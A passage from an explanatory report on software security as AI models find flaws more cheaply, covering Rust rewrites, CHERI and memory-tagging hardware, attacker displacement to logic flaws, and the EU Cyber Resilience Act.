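Two people have used AI to rewrite curl in Rust, one for a reported $8,600. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), was unimpressed. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, he points out that the models had curl's documentation and thousands of tests to work from, and that writing code once was never the difficult part. While the agents spent about three weeks turning 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, his project fixed about 200 bugs in the original. Somebody would have to keep copying such fixes into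 the Rust version or persuade curl's users and developers to switch to it.

He also doubts that the change would help much. Of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November, only 14 were mistakes that a language like Rust would probably have prevented. (The total also shows that curl was far from running out of flaws, even though Mythos Preview had found only one.)

Linux's leaders disagree about how much Rust would help the kernel. Greg Kroah-Hartman thinks it would have caught 80 percent of the kernel's past CVEs, while Linus Torvalds says it fixes a few easy bugs and leaves the logic errors, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). The benefit evidently varies a lot between programs, so a project should look at its own past flaws before it starts a rewrite. After a rewrite, attackers may turn to the flaws that remain.

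Rewriting software also adds new flaws. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, has replaced its basic commands for jobs like copying and deleting files with Rust versions. An audit found 113 problems in them, and Ubuntu's maker published 44 CVEs. The programmers had introduced these flaws during the rewrite, and none involved memory safety. One let the delete command bypass the safeguard against erasing the whole system.

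Ubuntu kept the old copy, move and delete commands until the new ones were ready, and other projects can do the same. The audit should still caution anyone planning to translate 100 million lines. A small library that reads untrusted images is a good candidate for translation, because memory errors there are dangerous and its output is easy to compare with the original's. Translation is a poor choice for a mature program whose worst flaws are logic errors.

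Embedded systems, the small computers inside machines and appliances, are harder to convert. Their software often controls hardware directly, which requires unsafe code, and some of their chips have no Rust compiler. But Google has used Rust in firmware for years, so the difficulty depends on the device. Where a rewrite is impractical, Arvinte and Cornelius recommend processors that can detect many memory errors while the old C code runs.

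## CHERI and memory tagging: hardware protection for code that will not be rewritten

A processor can stop many memory errors in old C and C++ programs without the programs being translated into Rust. The most thorough design is CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), in which every pointer carries bounds and permissions that the hardware enforces. SRI International and the University of Cambridge began work on it in 2010 with DARPA funding. Memory tagging, a lighter-weight method with weaker guarantees, is already in new iPhones. Both can block attacks on flaws that nobody has found yet, so they help protect machines whose owners rarely install patches.

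### How a pointer becomes a capability

A pointer tells a program where in memory to find something. On an ordinary processor it is just a number, and a program can use any number as a pointer. CHERI replaces it with a capability. On Arm's prototype chip, a capability has 64 bits for the address and another 64 for the range of memory it covers and what the program may do there, such as read, write or run code. One further bit, the validity tag, is stored where programs can't address it. The protection works as follows:

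1. When a program asks for memory, the allocator takes a capability for a large region and cuts a smaller one from it that covers only the new object.
2. The program can narrow a capability further, for example by making it read-only, but no instruction can widen one.
3. If ordinary data overwrites any part of a capability, the hardware clears the tag and the capability stops working. An attacker therefore can't forge a pointer by writing a number into memory.
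4. At every read, write or jump, the processor checks the tag, the bounds and the permissions, and refuses the access if any check fails.

In the password program from the previous section, the capability for `typed` would cover eight bytes. If an attacker enters 20 bytes, the processor writes the first eight normally but stops the program before writing the ninth, which is out of bounds. `correct` is still zero, so the account stays closed.

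CHERI has also stopped an attack on a flaw that AI found. Intel's *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* reports that Anthropic's early work with Mythos Preview found a buffer overflow in the FreeBSD operating system, CVE-2026-4747, that let an outsider take full control of a machine without logging in. CheriBSD, the CHERI version of FreeBSD, contains the same faulty code. *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) reports that a Cambridge researcher tried the first step of the attack on CheriBSD, and the bounds check stopped it before it could corrupt any memory.

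The check also crashed the operating system's kernel, which forces a reboot. Davis, whose company develops CHERI software, says this lowers the severity from critical to high. An attacker who can't take over a machine may still be able to crash it repeatedly, which could be dangerous at a hospital or a power station.

Compartments can limit that damage. A compartment is a part of a program that has capabilities only for the memory it needs. If a photo viewer runs its image decoder in a compartment, a malicious picture that takes over the decoder can't reach the rest of the program's data. If the decoder crashes, the viewer can show a broken-image icon and keep running. Programs can already isolate components in separate processes, but using many processes is slow. According to Microsoft Security Response Center's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022), creating a CHERI compartment can take as few resources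 as allocating memory.

Programmers still have to draw the boundaries between compartments correctly. If trusted code passes a compartment a pointer it should not have, the compartment gains access to memory it was not meant to reach. In *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026) accept that CHERI stops memory corruption but question how well these two systems isolate compartments.

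### Spatial and temporal safety

Bounds give a program spatial safety, which means it can't reach outside an object. They don't provide temporal safety, which would prevent use-after-free bugs, where a program uses an object after freeing its memory. A capability for freed memory still has valid bounds, so the program could use it to access whatever is stored there next.

Software has to provide the temporal part. The allocator puts freed memory in quarantine while another task searches the program's memory for capabilities, using their tags to recognize them, and cancels any that point into the quarantine. The allocator reuses the memory only after that task finishes. A simple version would freeze the program for seconds at a time, but newer versions do most of the work while the program runs. These newer versions don't protect the stack, where functions keep short-lived variables.

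In *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 439 past flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels and judged that CHERI would block 61 percent with temporal safety but only 35 percent without it. CheriBSD's kernel doesn't have temporal safety yet. Because kernels allocate and free memory so often, nobody knows whether the searches it requires would be fast enough.

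Li and colleagues estimated that CHERI with temporal safety would block 70 percent of a set of Linux driver flaws, compared with 84 percent for Rust. But making FreeBSD's kernel run entirely on capabilities took only seven months, and individual drivers often needed changes to just a couple of lines.

Microsoft's estimates also depend on temporal safety. *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020) judged that CHERI, combined with other defenses, would have stopped at least two thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. The Microsoft Security Response Center later put the share at about 43 percent with spatial safety alone and almost 70 percent if software also protects freed memory. If memory-safety flaws make up 70 percent of a program's vulnerabilities, stopping two thirds of them removes just under half of all its vulnerabilities.

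### How much old code has to change

Watson, Laurie and Richardson (2021), in *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, adapted about 6 million lines of C and C++ to CHERI in roughly three months of one person's work, changing 1,584 lines, or 0.026 percent. Most compatibility problems come from code that stores a pointer as an ordinary integer, which strips off the bounds. The compiler can find many of these places.

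That rate is probably too low for older or lower-level software. Earlier projects had reported rates of 0.1 percent, and 1.4 percent for the FreeBSD kernel. At 0.026 to 0.1 percent, the libgit2 library that Intel translated with AI would need about 30 to 110 of its 112,000 lines changed. The desktop study also left out web browsers and office suites, and the team ran the software only in an emulator, with limited testing.

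The team then reviewed past security problems in the same kind of software and judged which ones CHERI would have stopped:

| Software | Cases reviewed | Stopped by memory protection alone | Stopped with compartments as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| X11, which draws windows on screen | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Qt, a toolkit for building applications | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| KDE, a desktop and its applications | 28 | 4 | 12 |
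| Five libraries for images, fonts and XML | 22 | 8 | 22 |
| Total | 72 | 26 (36%) | 53 (74%) |

Light Blue Touchpaper's *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board* cites the 74 percent figure as an estimate of what CHERI can do. But about half of that protection comes from compartments that the team had only sketched on a whiteboard. Changing 0.026 percent of the code achieves the 36 percent figure, which also assumes temporal safety. That 36 percent is still valuable because it includes every flaw in the five libraries that could have let an attacker run code. KDE did badly because most of its flaws were logic errors.

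### What CHERI costs in speed

Arm's prototype, Morello, is a four-core processor built for a £187 million UK program called Digital Security by Design. The first boards shipped in January 2022. *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* (Watson, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports how much CHERI slowed a standard set of test programs. The initial slowdown was 28 percent. Compiling the programs to avoid a weakness in how Morello handles jumps cut this to 15 percent. On modified versions of the chip design, one hardware fix reduced the slowdown to 7.4 percent, and larger queues for pending writes reduced it to 5.7 percent. The team projects a slowdown of 2 to 3 percent for a chip optimized for CHERI.

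The difference between 15 and 3 percent could decide whether anyone buys the chip. According to the Microsoft Security Response Center, security features rarely spread if they slow a machine by more than 5 percent, and almost never if they slow it by more than 10 percent. Arm had only a year to fit CHERI into an existing processor, so *Dynamic performance*, another chapter of the report, warns against treating Morello's speed as a forecast. But the projection comes from people who developed CHERI and Morello, and it leaves out the slowdown from temporal safety.

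Independent tests on databases were less encouraging. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that CHERI generally slowed databases by 20 to 60 percent on Morello, while memory tagging slowed them by about 10 percent on a commercial server chip. CHERI slowed Redis by only 5 percent but LevelDB by 53 percent. Capabilities take up twice as much space as ordinary pointers, so programs that constantly follow pointers fit less of their data into the processor's cache. MySQL could not run because its encryption library had no suitable CHERI version.

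### Memory tagging and Apple's version of it

Memory tagging hardware divides memory into 16-byte blocks and labels each with one of 16 tags. The allocator puts the same tag into spare bits of the pointer. If the pointer's tag doesn't match the block's tag when the program uses the pointer, the processor reports a fault. The allocator also changes the block's tag when the program frees the memory, so an old pointer usually stops working.

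If the allocator picks tags at random, a bad pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the memory's tag. An attacker with 11 independent tries would have about an even chance of at least one match, although each failure could crash the program and alert someone. The allocator can reliably stop an overflow into the next object by giving neighbors different tags. But tagging misses an overflow within a single object, and an attacker who learns the tags doesn't have to guess.

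In return, tagging needs very few changes to old programs, because pointers stay the same size. Meignan--Masson and colleagues got all six databases in their study to work with tagging, but only four to work with CHERI. Most of the changes were in the code that allocates memory.

Arm published its Memory Tagging Extension in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* argues that it was too weak to stop attackers, because it didn't check access to some kinds of memory, such as global variables, and let chipmakers report a bad access after a delay that an attacker could exploit. Researchers have also bypassed tagging on Google's Pixel phones by working out the tags from differences in timing. Apple helped Arm design a stricter version, which Arm published in 2022.

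Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement on September 9, 2025, according to Privacy Guides' *Memory Integrity Enforcement Changes the Game on iOS* (2025). It combines the stricter tagging with allocators that keep different types of data apart and with measures to keep the tags secret. On the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, it is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. Google had offered tagging only to at-risk Android users who opted in. Apple's own hackers tried to rebuild real spyware attacks to get past the new protection, and failed every time.

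### How the protections fared against AI in 2026

TechRadar reports that Calif, a small security company, got past Apple's new memory protection with the help of Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic gave it access to in April 2026. Calif found flaws in macOS on April 25 and by May 1 had a working exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a Mac with Apple's M5 chip and the protection switched on. Mythos Preview found the flaws quickly because they were of familiar types, but getting past the protection required Calif's experts. Calif reported the flaws to Apple and withheld the technical details until Apple could fix them.

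Calif took six days to beat a defense that Apple had spent five years building. The defense still has value, because the attack needed two flaws, a foothold on the machine, one of the best models available and specialists whom few criminals could hire. Apple said it aimed to make such attacks much more expensive. But models have improved since May, and each improvement could reduce the need for specialists.

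The test CHERI passed with the FreeBSD flaw was easier than the one Apple's protection faced, because the FreeBSD exploits were written for ordinary processors, whereas Calif designed its exploit to work despite Apple's protection. When Joly and colleagues set out to attack CheriBSD in 2020, they wrote working exploits for several kinds of flaw.

CHERI should still hold up better as AI improves, because its bounds checks don't depend on a secret that a model could help an attacker learn. Attackers would have to find flaws that the checks don't cover, or places where software has set the bounds too wide. Li and colleagues found code in CheriBSD's kernel that could create overly broad capabilities if an attacker reached it.

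### Why so few chips have CHERI

Filardo, Laurie and colleagues (2024), who include several of CHERI's designers, suggested that CHERI might be the fastest route to widespread memory safety. So far, memory tagging has spread faster. In early 2026, most CHERI users were still evaluating it or running prototypes and early pilots, according to *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026), a report from the CHERI Alliance, which promotes the technology.

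The nearest opportunity may be in small devices. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes CHERIoT, a version of CHERI that Microsoft Research developed for the simple chips in appliances, sensors and industrial equipment. CHERIoT has built-in temporal safety and compartments. Companies such as Codasip and SCI Semiconductor are working on CHERI hardware, but the CHERI Alliance lists a shortage of production chips among the main barriers to adoption.

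Codasip's processors and CHERIoT use RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company may use in its chips. The UK government's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* found growing interest in CHERI among RISC-V developers. A common standard for CHERI on RISC-V would let the same compilers and programs work on chips from different companies, but it was still incomplete in early 2026.

Software is further along. Developers have ported about 10,000 open-source packages to CheriBSD, according to the CHERI Alliance's *User space support*, but they have concentrated on desktop programs, so servers and embedded devices need more work. The UK's public research funder also funds a nonprofit engineering group to improve open-source CHERI software (Murray 2026, *The Capable Hub*).

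The main obstacle is that software companies don't want to adapt their programs to chips that nobody sells, and chipmakers don't want to sell chips that have no software. Customers could break this deadlock by asking for CHERI, but they can't easily see what they would gain, while the loss of speed shows up in benchmarks. A router that resists attacks looks the same in the shop as one that doesn't, and the buyer may never learn which attacks it stopped.

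Apple avoided this problem because it designs the chip, writes the operating system and sells the phone. Most other device makers depend on several suppliers, and one of them would have to spend money before the others did.

The CHERI Alliance wants governments and industry to pay for demonstrations, shared tools, training and chip development, and to signal demand through their purchasing. UK funding has already produced a prototype and a lot of software, so purchasing looks like the most useful next step. If a defense ministry promised to buy CHERI equipment, a chipmaker would have a customer before the wider market existed. The promised purchase would have to be large enough to cover the cost of developing a new chip, and would work better if several governments agreed on the same standard.

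### How long replacement takes

Even successful hardware spreads slowly. Six years passed between Arm's first memory tagging specification and the iPhone 17. CHERI took about 12 years from its first research funding to Morello, and four years later it was still mostly in trials. Customers then have to replace their existing devices. Older iPhones will never get memory tagging, though Apple can improve their software.

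If every new device had the protection and owners replaced the same share of their equipment each year, the share protected after t years would be t/L, where L is the number of years a device stays in use. If phones last four years, half of them would be protected after two. If industrial controllers last 20 years, a tenth would be protected after two years and half after ten.

The CHERI Alliance sees some of its best early markets in telecoms, defense and critical infrastructure, partly because equipment there stays in service for so long. The owners of this equipment have the most to gain from a chip that protects old code, but they will also wait longest for it because they replace equipment so rarely. A water utility that installs 20-year controllers without such protection in 2026 could still be running them in 2045.

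## Whether attackers would turn to logic and configuration flaws

Memory-safe languages and hardware do little about logic and configuration flaws. According to the displacement argument, attackers who lose their memory-safety flaws will switch to these other kinds, so the gain in security will be smaller than the share of flaws removed. As a formula:

reduction in attacks = m × (1 − s)

Here m is the share of attacks that rely on memory-safety flaws, and s is the share of those attacks that attackers replace with another kind.

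If displacement is full, s is 1, and attackers break into as many systems as before at about the same cost, using a different mix of flaws. If displacement is partial, s is below 1 and the number of attacks falls. The replacement attacks should also be worse for the attacker, who would otherwise have chosen them already. An attacker may need three flaws where one used to be enough, settle for less access, or pick an easier victim.

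### How many attacks use memory-safety flaws?

The share of memory-safety flaws depends heavily on which flaws one counts:

| Flaws counted | Period | Memory-safety share |
|---|---|---|
| All CVEs | January 2024 to September 2026 | 17.3% |
| CVEs in Glasswing firms' products | Same | 36.3% |
| CVEs in the products of 26 other large non-Chinese firms | Same | 19.8% |
| Flaws in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities | June 2024 to June 2025 | Roughly 18% or more |
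| Zero-days tracked by Google | 2025 | About 35% |

The first three figures come from Mosk. They are far below Wallach's 70 percent for critical C and C++ programs because the CVE list covers all kinds of software. Before Glasswing, a third of the CVEs outside the Glasswing firms came from three organizations that specialize in website plugins and small web applications, where memory errors are rare.

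Only about 1 percent of CVEs are known to have been exploited within three months, so the last two rows are better guides to m. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) ranks the mistakes behind 182 exploited flaws. Three kinds of memory error in the top ten account for 32 of the flaws, or 18 percent. The full share is probably higher, because rarer memory errors didn't make the list. Command injection ranked first, with 20 flaws. In this attack, someone enters a command where the program expects data, and the program runs it.

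The zero-day figure comes from *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of 90 zero-days. The review gives no separate share for phones and browsers, but that share is probably above 35 percent, because the review describes use-after-free bugs as a leading way to attack browsers and operating-system kernels.

Most exploited flaws were therefore not memory errors even before any large-scale move to Rust. Attackers who switch would be doing what many others already do. The true share of logic flaws may be higher than the counts show. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) warns that attacks on login and permission checks can be hard to detect. Missing authorization ranked fourth among disclosed flaws but didn't make the top ten for exploited ones. Configuration flaws are mostly absent from all these counts, because a CVE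 normally describes a fault in a product, not one customer's weak password.

### Why AI finds memory errors more easily

A model can check a suspected memory error by running the program with a hostile input. If the program crashes or a memory checker raises an alarm, the error is real. Anthropic's researchers have said they focused on memory corruption because it is relatively easy to confirm.

A missing permission check doesn't crash anything. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, give an example from a billing application, simplified here:

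```python
@login_required                     # the user must be logged in
def show_invoice(number):
    return find_invoice(number)     # but whose invoice is it?
```

Consider an application that lets any customer read another customer's invoice by changing the invoice number. The program works normally, and the same code would be correct if all users were meant to share their invoices. To recognize the flaw, a model has to work out that these invoices should be private.

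Such flaws can do a lot of damage. In November 2025, a broken permission check in OpenReview, a platform that many machine-learning conferences use for peer review, exposed the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 papers. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

### Mosk's results by type of flaw

Mosk divides flaws according to whether an automatic test can confirm them. Machine-verifiable flaws include memory errors and injection. Complex weaknesses include missing permission checks, broken logins, weak cryptography and errors of timing. If Mythos Preview were good only at producing crashes, disclosures of complex weaknesses should have lagged behind at the Glasswing firms. They roughly doubled:

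| Type of flaw | Estimated rise in disclosures | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety | 90% | 23% to 195% |
| All except memory-safety | 116% | 38% to 236% |
| Machine-verifiable | 128% | 56% to 234% |
| Complex | 105% | 32% to 220% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the four estimates means little. In absolute terms, each firm disclosed about 17 additional complex weaknesses and 18 additional machine-verifiable flaws a month. These totals again include outsiders' reports, so they don't prove that the model itself found the complex weaknesses.

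The outside bug hunters who moved from Glasswing firms' code to other software didn't shift toward flaws that are harder for AI to find. This is a small test, but it suggests that attackers may also find it easier to change targets than methods. However, a bug hunter paid per report has different incentives from a spy.

### Can models find logic flaws?

Anthropic's disclosure list shows that attackers could use AI models to find logic flaws. Of the 95 CVEs it listed in early November 2026, about 68 were memory errors and 15 were failures of authentication, authorization or cryptography. One of the 15 let an outsider become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat. Another let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity to programs using the wolfSSL library. The list probably understates what the models can do with logic flaws, because many of the projects are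 C programs and Anthropic deliberately looked for memory errors.

AI agents did less well in tests on web applications. For *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 132 real logic flaws, disguised the applications so that models wouldn't recognize them, and had six AI agents attack working copies. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23 percent of its attempts. Together, the six agents exploited 63 of the 132 flaws.

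More time and money barely helped. On ten flaws that had defeated all six agents, attempts of up to an hour and $50 succeeded 8 times in 160. In the main test, agents most often failed because they never identified the rule they were supposed to break. In one case, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects but missed that a software release was unpublished and that its user shouldn't have been able to download it.

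By contrast, *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that an agent using the model GLM-5.3 reproduced 84.5 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, a test that counts a crash as proof of success. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because CyberGym gives the agent a description of each flaw.

The web test underestimates real attackers in two other ways. It hid the software's identity, which real attackers would know. When Yang and colleagues restored it for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21 to 41 percent. Some of that gain came from recall of published flaws, which wouldn't help with new ones. The test also doesn't measure the strongest models, because OpenAI's safeguards blocked every attempt by GPT-6 Astra.

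Better instructions may matter as much as better models. Duarte and colleagues used MiniMax-2.5, an open-weight model that had come last in the other test, to look for 30 known access-control flaws in 25 web applications. The model found three when left to explore the code on its own. It usually ended its search after reading a small part of the application.

Their tool, ABSENTIA, first lists every route, meaning every kind of request that the application accepts. For each one, the model then has to:

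1. state what the route is supposed to guarantee, such as that only an invoice's owner can read it;
2. find the code that enforces this;
3. try to describe a request that the code would accept but the rule forbids.

With this procedure, the same model found 19 of the 30, while two standard code scanners found none. Another model, used as a checker, confirmed only 51 percent of all the tool's findings, so someone would still have to do a lot of triage. The tool also had an easier job than the agents in the web test, which had to carry out a working attack and could read the source code in only half of their attempts.

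Attackers can use the same procedure on open-source applications. But defenders know what the rules are meant to be, which gives them an advantage they lack with memory errors. For example, a company can tell its model that invoices are private, while an attacker has to guess.

### What happened when browsers and phones became harder to attack

Browsers are the most encouraging example. They accounted for less than 10 percent of the zero-days Google tracked in 2025, a historic low and well below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think browser hardening is working, but they add that attackers have become better at hiding.

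Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, the number in business software and equipment rose from 36 to 43, a record 48 percent of the total. Many of these were simple injection or permission flaws, which can give an attacker control without the difficult work of corrupting memory.

This looks only partly like displacement, because the attackers weren't all the same people. Spyware companies mainly wanted phones and browsers, while Chinese espionage groups concentrated on network equipment. A spyware company hired to read one journalist's messages can't use a firewall flaw instead. Some of the growth in attacks on business equipment would probably have happened even if browsers had stayed easy to attack.

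The number of zero-days on phones fell from 17 in 2023 to 9 in 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025, even though Android's memory-safety flaws had become much rarer. Part of the rebound reflects harder work for attackers, because several attacks now needed three or more flaws. Each flaw counts as a separate zero-day, so the count can rise even when the number of attacks stays the same.

These attackers still used memory errors. To escape the browser, they used flaws in the operating system or in the software that controls graphics chips, and several of these flaws were memory errors. Others settled for partial access to the device. One exploit used a single memory error in Samsung's C++ image-reading library, which lacked some modern protections, to reach the phone's photos and videos.

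So far, attackers have often moved to memory errors in less protected code. They couldn't do that if the remaining code were also memory-safe, and nobody has yet seen what phone attackers would do then. Exploit prices would measure the added difficulty better than the number of flaws per attack, but Google's review doesn't cover them.

### How much of the benefit survives

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted about 200 CVEs that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025, although software makers and researchers were publishing many more CVEs. This suggests that something other than the supply of flaws limits attackers. If attackers already have more flaws than they can use, taking away one kind may not stop many of these attackers. The steady count is the best evidence for a high value of s, though attacks discovered later could still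 raise the 2026 figure.

If attackers replace half the attacks they lose, eliminating memory-safety flaws would prevent about 9 percent of attacks when m is 18 percent, and about 18 percent when m is 35 percent. These figures are rough because m here is a share of exploited flaws rather than of attacks, and attackers use some flaws far more than others.

The figure of one half is an assumption, and the true figure must vary a lot by target. For phones and browsers, most of the benefit probably remains, because memory errors matter more there and an attacker who wants a particular person's phone has few alternatives. For business software and network equipment, little of it may remain. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that CISA's review of 2024 and 2025 found that most compromises came from opportunistic criminals scanning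 the internet for known flaws. A criminal who will take any victim can easily switch to whichever flaw still works. Better AI will also make switching easier unless defenders find the logic flaws first.

### Measures against the remaining flaws

Injection is the easiest of the remaining classes to eliminate, because the mistake is similar in every program. Programmers can use database functions that accept the user's text separately from the command, so the database never treats the text as an instruction. The fix is old, but many vendors still don't apply it everywhere. In CISA's catalog, 41.5 percent of exploited flaws belong to types that have been among MITRE's 25 worst nearly every year since 2019.

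Developers need to audit each application's permission checks. Before every release, they can run a tool like ABSENTIA, which rechecks only the routes whose code has changed. They should also write new tests for each repair. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), a study of 46 such flaws, points out that an application's existing tests rarely try the request and user role involved in the flaw, so a bad patch can pass them.

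Another option is to block forbidden requests while the application runs. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a system that does this and uses a language model for at most 12 percent of requests. The system blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests. However, to stop one customer from reading another's invoice, it needs information about who owns each invoice.

To reduce configuration flaws, CISA wants manufacturers to automate setup and updates, and it advises buyers to ask for phishing-resistant login methods that are on by default. For example, a router can't go online with its factory password if the owner has to choose a new one first.

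## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: secure design as a legal duty

The European Union will soon legally require secure default settings, which CISA can only recommend. Its *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers nearly all hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Foreign manufacturers have to comply too. The Act mostly excludes websites and cloud services unless a product relies on them to function, as a smart lock may rely on its maker's servers.

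Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since September 11, 2026. Most of the other duties begin on December 11, 2027. The European Commission repeated that date in July 2026 in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, so companies have little reason to expect a delay. Products already on the market by then fall only under the reporting duty unless the manufacturer later modifies them substantially, so the Act does little for routers bought in 2026.

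### A router from design to end of support

Suppose a company designs a home router in 2027 and starts selling it in January 2028.

| Stage | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Design | Assess the security risks, limit the ways into the router from outside, and include protections that reduce the damage from an attack |
| Before sale | List the software components, document the design and tests, and show that the router meets the requirements |
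| Sale | Deliver the router with secure settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and state the month and year when support ends |
| Support | Test the router regularly, fix flaws without delay and supply free security updates, which install automatically unless the owner opts out |
| Attack | Report the exploited flaw within 24 hours and inform affected users |
| End of support | Notify owners through the router, if that is technically feasible |

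Most manufacturers can check their own products. But routers are on a list of "important" products, whose makers can do this only if they follow approved European standards. Otherwise an outside body has to examine the router. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced the first of more than 30 planned standards in November 2026. The standard sets out general principles. Detailed standards for particular types of product will come later, so with 13 months left, router makers don't yet know everything they will have to prove.

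The component list only has to cover the top level of software. If the router uses a program that contains a faulty library, the list may name the program but leave out the library. Many companies had this problem with Log4Shell, because the faulty Apache software was often inside other packages. The manufacturer also doesn't have to show customers the list.

Manufacturers must provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. A router put on the market in January 2028 would get updates until at least January 2033, and for longer if people can reasonably expect to keep using it. Manufacturers must also keep each update available for at least ten years, so owners could still download a fix released in December 2032 in 2042.

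Once the manufacturer learns that criminals are exploiting a flaw in the router, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to describe the general nature of the flaw and what users can do about it. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go through a single online platform to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Response teams in other countries where the router is sold then normally receive them, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026).

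A manufacturer's duty to fix flaws ends when support for the product ends. The Act sets no end date for reporting attacks, but a report doesn't help much if nobody is going to write a patch. The Act also doesn't make owners replace an unsupported router, so they can keep using it.

A manufacturer that breaks the main rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with more than €600 million in revenue. National authorities can also have a product withdrawn or recalled.

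### Who is responsible for open-source code?

The router will almost certainly contain open-source software. Volunteers who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act, and neither do projects that make no money from their software. The router's manufacturer has to choose the software carefully and deal with its flaws.

The Act places lighter duties on open-source software stewards, the foundations and companies that give lasting support to commercially useful open-source projects. Stewards can't be fined, but they must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that they help develop the software.

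A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component has to tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. This could help with the shortage of repairs seen in the Linux kernel and on Anthropic's dashboard, because companies that profit from the code would supply patches along with their reports. It could also make the flood of reports worse. If 50 router makers scan the same library with the same AI model, the maintainer may receive 50 reports of the same flaw, with several different patches.

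### Which duties matter more when AI finds flaws cheaply?

Automatic updates are probably the Act's most valuable requirement. Attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit within hours, and most people never open their router's settings page. In the f × p × d formula, automatic updates raise d, the share of patches installed in time, even if the owner does nothing.

The Act also requires manufacturers to release security fixes separately from new features where they can. This gives owners less reason to fear that an update will change how their router works. But a patch that contains only a security fix is easier for an attacker to analyze. Manufacturers may withhold the details of a fixed flaw until users have had a chance to install the patch, but this delay will protect users less as AI models get better at working out the flaw from the patch itself.

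The minimum support period also matters more than it did in 2024, because an AI model can now cheaply search a ten-year-old router's software for vulnerabilities, which used to be a poor use of an expert's time. Five years of updates is a big improvement on none, but a router used for ten years would have no guaranteed patches for the last five.

### Could "known" flaws include whatever an AI scan would find?

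The Act bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. It doesn't define "known", but it defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an attacker could effectively use under practical operating conditions. Sorena's *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch*, a software vendor's summary of the Commission's answers to common questions, adds that existing protections count when deciding whether a vulnerability is exploitable. A flaw in a part of a router that attackers can't reach might therefore not prevent its sale.

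Taken alone, this rule rewards companies for not looking for flaws. A manufacturer that scans its router with an AI model and confirms a serious flaw clearly knows about it, while a competitor that never ran the scan can say it didn't know.

Another part of the Act removes much of that reward by requiring "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security. When an AI scan costs a few thousand dollars and most of the industry runs one, a test program without one will be hard to call effective. Regulators could punish a company for failing to look for flaws, even if the ones it missed never count as known. Regulators can't test this argument until the duty takes effect in December 2027.

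Counting everything a model flags as "known" would be a mistake, because many of those findings are false alarms or bugs that no attacker could use, and triage takes time. It would make more sense for the coming European standards to specify a scan, the parts of the product it must cover, and how serious a confirmed flaw must be to delay a launch. The standards would need frequent revision, since a scan that was thorough in 2026 may be inadequate two years later.

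The Commission's guidance already gives companies some room to delay fixes. *Product Risks Today* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that a manufacturer that discovers a flaw just before launch may weigh the danger against a good reason to delay the fix briefly, such as fixing several flaws together in a slightly later release. Saving money is not a good enough reason on its own. ENISA advises companies to record each such decision, name someone responsible for it and set a date to review it.

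The EU's new product liability rules may put more pressure on companies than the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement that products ship without known exploitable vulnerabilities. For products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by the lack of a security update it could have supplied. It can argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, but that will be difficult if a widely available AI model finds it in an afternoon. The rules mainly protect private individuals, however, so a company that loses a week's production to ransomware has to rely on its contract or on other laws.

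### The American and British approaches

The United States has relied mostly on persuasion. CISA launched its secure-by-design pledge in May 2024 with 68 companies, and hundreds joined later. They promised to try to make measurable progress within a year on seven goals:

- wider use of multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password;
- fewer default passwords;
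- fewer flaws of at least one common type;
- more customers installing patches;
- a public policy for receiving reports of flaws;
- accurate and timely CVE records;
- better records that customers can use to detect a break-in.

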